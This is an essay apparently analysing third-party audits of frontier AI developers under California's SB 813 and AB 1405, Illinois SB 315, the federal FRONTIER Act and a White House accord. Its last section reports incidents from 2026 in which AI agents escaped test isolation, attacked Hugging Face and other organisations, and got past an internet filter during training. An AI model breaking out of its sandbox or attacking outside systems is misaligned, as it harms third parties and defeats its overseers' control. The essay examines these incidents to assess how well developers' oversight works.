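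California has required large developers to follow their own published frameworks since SB 53 took effect in 2026, but it does not require an audit. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate qualified auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). AB 1405 creates a register, and from 2029 only registered auditors may check an AI company's compliance with state law. These auditors may not examine their own earlier work, and they must report whether the company followed its internal safety standards.

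According to Mondaq, neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. SB 813 offers an incentive instead. If someone sues over harm from a model, the company's audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The exact meaning of that phrase is unclear, so nobody yet knows how much protection an audit provides.

Nine days later, the governor brought the deadlines forward. Under the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), officials must publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and set up the register by 1 December 2027. The order also asked for expert advice on placing IVOs inside developers' offices and on requiring independent verification of developers' frameworks. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the order revived parts of a bill that Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

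The central recommendation of the experts' November report is that the state should set the baseline standards instead of the companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed IVOs would turn these standards into tests and assess developers continuously. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the report is not binding and its proposals need legislation. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December.

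Members of Congress from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, taking it from a broader bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The sponsors want uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill has not become law and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

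The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two checks. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a yearly audit of its compliance with its own framework. A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also need a licensed IVO to assess whether its framework and safeguards are adequate.

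On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise that no court can enforce. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

| Measure | Status | Outside audit | What the auditor judges |
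|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits from 2028 | Yearly, compulsory | Compliance with the Act, including the company's own framework |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law | Voluntary | Compliance with state law, including adherence to internal safety standards |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Yearly, compulsory | Compliance with the framework and, for the largest developers, its adequacy |
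| White House Accord | Voluntary promise | Promised | No criteria that a court could enforce |

### Why an audit can make promises costly

A company that writes its own audit criteria can make the audit easier by promising less. Suppose that a safety promise is worth *B* a year to a company in trust from customers, officials and its own staff. The company has a chance *m* of breaking the promise in any year and a chance *d* that a breach becomes public, which would cost it *C*. It then pays to make the promise when:

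*B* > *mdC*

In an invented example, a company promises to finish certain tests before every release. The promise is worth $5 million a year (*B*), the company has a 20 per cent chance of breaking it each year (*m*), and a public breach would cost $100 million (*C*). If only one breach in ten becomes public, the promise costs $2 million a year on average (0.2 × 0.1 × 100) and is worth making. If an auditor exposes nine breaches in ten, the average cost rises to $18 million a year, and the company would do better without the promise.

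The company could instead break the promise less often. If better controls cost $3 million a year and cut the chance of a breach to 2 per cent, the promise would cost $4.8 million in total (3 + 0.02 × 0.9 × 100), slightly less than it is worth. If the controls cost $4 million, the total would be $5.8 million and the company would drop the promise. An audit can therefore strengthen self-regulation when promises are cheap to keep, but it can also lead companies to remove expensive promises from their written policies.

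An audit may also make a promise worth more, because people have better reason to believe it. If the audit raised the promise's value to $6 million, the company would keep the promise even with the more expensive controls. Some British companies gained this benefit when they kept a voluntary audit. The benefit depends on customers and officials reading frameworks closely enough to notice a strong one.

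A company can escape a promise more easily by making it vague than by deleting it. Replacing "before every release" with "as appropriate", for example, makes a breach much harder to prove. Financial auditors should refuse criteria that are too vague to check. But Facebook's auditor accepted management's definitions when the law was vague, and an AI auditor could do the same.

A company can weaken its written safety policy without weakening its practice. It may, for example, stop promising to test every model before release but continue to test them all. Its engineers would still find it harder to argue for delaying a launch, because a written rule is easier to point to than a habit. To find out whether audits had changed practice, a researcher would have to count the tests as well as read the policy.

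Lawmakers can make it harder to weaken a framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, and federal officials would set minimum requirements. Because only changes require a justification, a company writing its first framework would have a reason to promise little and add more once it was sure it could keep its promises. Minimum requirements avoid this problem if officials know enough to set them well.

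### What the companies' documents show

Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 looks at first like an example of this incentive. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old pledge was bold, and outsiders might have noticed if Anthropic had broken it.

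The timing makes the Illinois audit an unlikely cause. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the state legislature passed the bill on 29 May, three months after the rewrite. Anthropic might have foreseen an audit law somewhere, but that would be hard to prove. California's SB 53 is a more likely cause, because from the start of 2026 it made developers legally responsible for following their frameworks. But Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for that law in December 2025 and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary, so it had less legal reason to weaken that policy.

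Competition explains the change more directly, because the new condition is about competitors. A company that pauses alone may lose customers and staff to a rival while the danger continues elsewhere. OpenAI had made a similar allowance in April 2025, before any of these laws existed. Its revised Preparedness Framework let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it acknowledged the adjustment publicly and met other conditions.

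The two explanations predict different changes to the smaller promises. Competition should mainly weaken promises that slow a company down, whether or not an auditor can check them. An audit should weaken promises that are easy to check and easy to break, including deadlines that have little to do with competition. Anthropic's current policy still contains several precise promises that are easy to check and break, such as the deadlines for Risk Reports and the number of employees who see them unredacted. A company that mostly feared an auditor would have had good reason to leave these numbers out.

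Other parts of the policy fit the audit explanation better. Whether a full external review is due depends partly on the judgement of Anthropic's own officers and trustees, and the yearly third-party review does not cover outcomes. Anthropic's commitments are therefore most precise where a breach would embarrass it least, although procedures are also easier to specify than outcomes.

On balance, the documents suggest that competition caused the largest change, and they show no clear effect of audit laws so far. Competition and audits could still reinforce each other. A company under pressure from rivals is more likely to break an expensive promise, so if an auditor exposes breaches, making that promise is riskier than it would be in a less competitive market. In the formula, competition raises *m*, the audit raises *d*, and the cost depends on *m* multiplied by *d*.

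Separate compliance documents may matter more than any single change of wording. OpenAI also has two documents, a Frontier Governance Framework and a Preparedness Framework. A company with two documents can leave its ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and put only the promises it is sure to keep in the one an auditor reads. An audit then gives the company little reason to abandon its ambitions. But no compulsory audit would cover the voluntary policy, and many readers would assume that a clean opinion applied to both documents. Auditors could reduce the confusion by naming the document they used as criteria and listing the public promises they did not examine.

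The clearest sign that audits are being anticipated is legal advice. The law firm Cooley advises developers to build "audit-ready governance structures" well before 2028 and to keep consistent records of evaluations, safety tests and incidents. It also warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing gaps between policy and practice, and advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential.

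Better records would help an auditor and might help engineers who need to know what a colleague tested last month. The advice about privilege could weaken the company's own checking, because if engineers learn to send awkward findings to a lawyer first, fewer colleagues may see them. These are a law firm's recommendations and don't show what any developer has done.

### Whether a legal duty invites the minimum

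Matt O'Shaughnessy warns that companies do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, a concern that applies directly to Illinois. He and his colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology want audits to examine AI companies' internal incentives as well as their technology, which requires cooperation from managers.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, worries more about what companies do without a law. She told Jefferson Public Radio that they may test models to reassure the public without sincerely trying to find problems, and that strong legal requirements can prevent this. In a spring 2026 survey, about three in four Californians said the government should require tests of advanced models.

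O'Shaughnessy and Bauer-Kahan can both be right, because a law can require a difficult test without making anyone care about the result. Much depends on what "strong" means. A law that specifies what to test and lets an outsider choose how would stop a developer from staging an easy test. Illinois mostly leaves the choice of tests and thresholds to the developer, so it gives little of the protection Bauer-Kahan describes and is still open to O'Shaughnessy's objection. Its auditors can catch a developer that skips a promised test but are less able to fault one for promising an easy test.

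Policy experts disagree about whether to leave that choice with developers. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53's approach, under which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies verify their claims. They argue that companies hold much of the expertise and that governments would risk locking in bad rules by writing detailed ones too early. They also say that how detailed frameworks must be is one of the main decisions California still has to make.

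Several contributors to the report moved to organisations it concerns after working on it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar now works for Anthropic, Michael Chen for California's emergency services office, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, for OpenAI. The report's argument is reasonable, but it favours an arrangement that most developers would prefer to detailed state rules.

Less than a week later, the governor's experts recommended that the state set the baseline itself. Their recommendation on IVOs is not surprising, since one of them, Gillian Hadfield, had long proposed licensed private regulators. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the state could set a few minimum requirements and let companies write the rest, much as Ayres and Braithwaite suggested for enforced self-regulation. A company would then gain nothing by weakening its framework below the minimum, though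 it could still weaken any commitments that went beyond the minimum.

For very large developers, the FRONTIER Act would instead have an IVO judge whether the framework itself is good enough, so a developer could no longer pass by writing easy criteria. But the bill defines adequate safeguards as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. No auditor can measure the chance of such a catastrophe with any confidence. Auditors can check whether a developer followed its framework, but they mostly cannot answer the more important question of whether the framework is adequate.

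The bill would also influence how IVOs write their reports. An IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, but would keep it if it had already reported the failure and recommended adequate corrections that the developer did not make. This gives IVOs a reason to report problems, but it also gives a cautious IVO a reason to list every conceivable weakness, which may make it hard for the developer to tell which recommendations matter.

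### Reviews that developers have already accepted

Developers already let outsiders examine their models, on very different terms. The table compares two voluntary arrangements with what Illinois will require and what California's experts propose.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator can see | Who controls the published result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | The model, a version without the usual restrictions, and some of OpenAI's own test scores | OpenAI had to approve METR's post. |
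| METR staff inside Anthropic since October 2026 | Roughly what an employee sees | METR, but Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories. |
| Illinois audit from 2028 | What the auditor needs to judge compliance and internal controls | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report. State officials receive the report directly from it. |
| IVOs in the California experts' proposal | The models, with "sufficient access" throughout development | State regulators receive the unredacted findings. |

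More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 that sets a higher standard than most current practice. They want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also want each developer to give several groups of evaluators the same access as its own safety staff. METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to this standard, but METR is the only group there with that much access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has pledged to match the commitment to embedded evaluators, according to the news agency ANI (2026).

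Evaluators with editorial control can still face pressure. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies because they want to keep working with them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes him and reports that the governor's experts want the state to consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself. The experts also suggest a surcharge on auditors' fees to pay for public computing facilities. The surcharge would make audits slightly more expensive and give reluctant developers another reason to buy small ones.

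An embedded evaluator might have more influence on a company's own checks than an auditor who visits once a year, because he can hear about a disputed test result while there is still time to delay a launch. Engineers might raise more concerns if they know that someone independent is listening. But they might also take their concerns to him instead of their managers, and the company would lose the habit of resolving them itself. METR's time at Anthropic has been too short to show either effect.

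If California made embedding compulsory, as the governor's order contemplates, staff could see the same evaluator differently. Anthropic can say that it invited METR because it takes safety seriously. An official inspector would have a firmer right to stay, which matters when the findings are unwelcome, but employees may be more guarded.

### Who found the faults of 2026

Several AI models attacked real computer systems in 2026 during tests by their developers. Someone had to notice each attack, so these incidents show how well the companies' own checks worked at the time.

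In the best-known attack, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack and disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them. Outsiders then added much of the detail. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

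Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) dates these evaluations back to April. The company disclosed the breaches itself, which counts in its favour, but its checks had not stopped them, and the announcement came about three months after the earliest evaluations. The governor's order likewise refers to AI agents that hacked other companies "undetected for months".

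OpenAI caught a later incident more quickly. On 20 September, one of its agents got past an internet filter during training and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India (2026). OpenAI stopped the training run. The faster response may reflect closer monitoring after the scandal over Hugging Face more than any lasting improvement.

A yearly audit might have found the weak isolation that made the three-day attack possible, though it could not have interrupted the attack itself. Whether it found the weakness would depend first on the audit criteria. If a company had committed in its framework to isolating every dangerous test from the internet, an auditor could have checked whether it did. If the framework did not cover isolation, the company could have passed a compliance audit a week before the attack.

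An auditor's chance of finding the weakness would also depend on how common it was. Suppose an auditor picks 59 evaluations at random and can recognise a badly configured one. If 3 per cent are faulty, the auditor has about an 83 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.97⁵⁹). If only 0.3 per cent are faulty, the chance falls to about 16 per cent. The auditor would do better to concentrate on the tests in which models have the tools to attack other systems, or to hire specialists to try to escape the test environment.

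An auditor who checks compliance with an incident-reporting rule will pass a company that had nothing to report, so the legal definition of an incident also matters. An earlier text of the Illinois bill counted loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it caused death or bodily injury. Under that definition, the attack on Hugging Face would have needed to qualify on another ground, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control. California's experts want to widen the state's definition and cut the time for reporting a critical incident from 15 days to 48 hours.

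Other people may find faults that neither the company nor an auditor looks for. The experts would extend California's whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. In the same week as their report, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks. A lawsuit can hold a company responsible for harm regardless of what its framework promised, so companies gain less by promising little. But Cooley expects audit findings to become evidence in such cases, so the threat of a lawsuit may also make developers want a less thorough audit.

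An embedded evaluator could estimate what share of its own faults a company catches by looking for faults without first seeing the company's list. A list of known incidents cannot show this share, because it omits the faults nobody found. Suppose the company has recorded 40 faults and the evaluator finds 20, of which 10 are already on the company's list. If those 20 are typical, the company has caught about half of all its faults, and the total is about 80 (40 ÷ 0.5). In practice both would tend to find the obvious faults, so the true total would probably be higher and the company's share lower. If METR or another evaluator made this estimate before January 2028 and again afterwards, the comparison would show whether developers were catching a larger share of their own faults, regardless of any changes to the wording of their policies.
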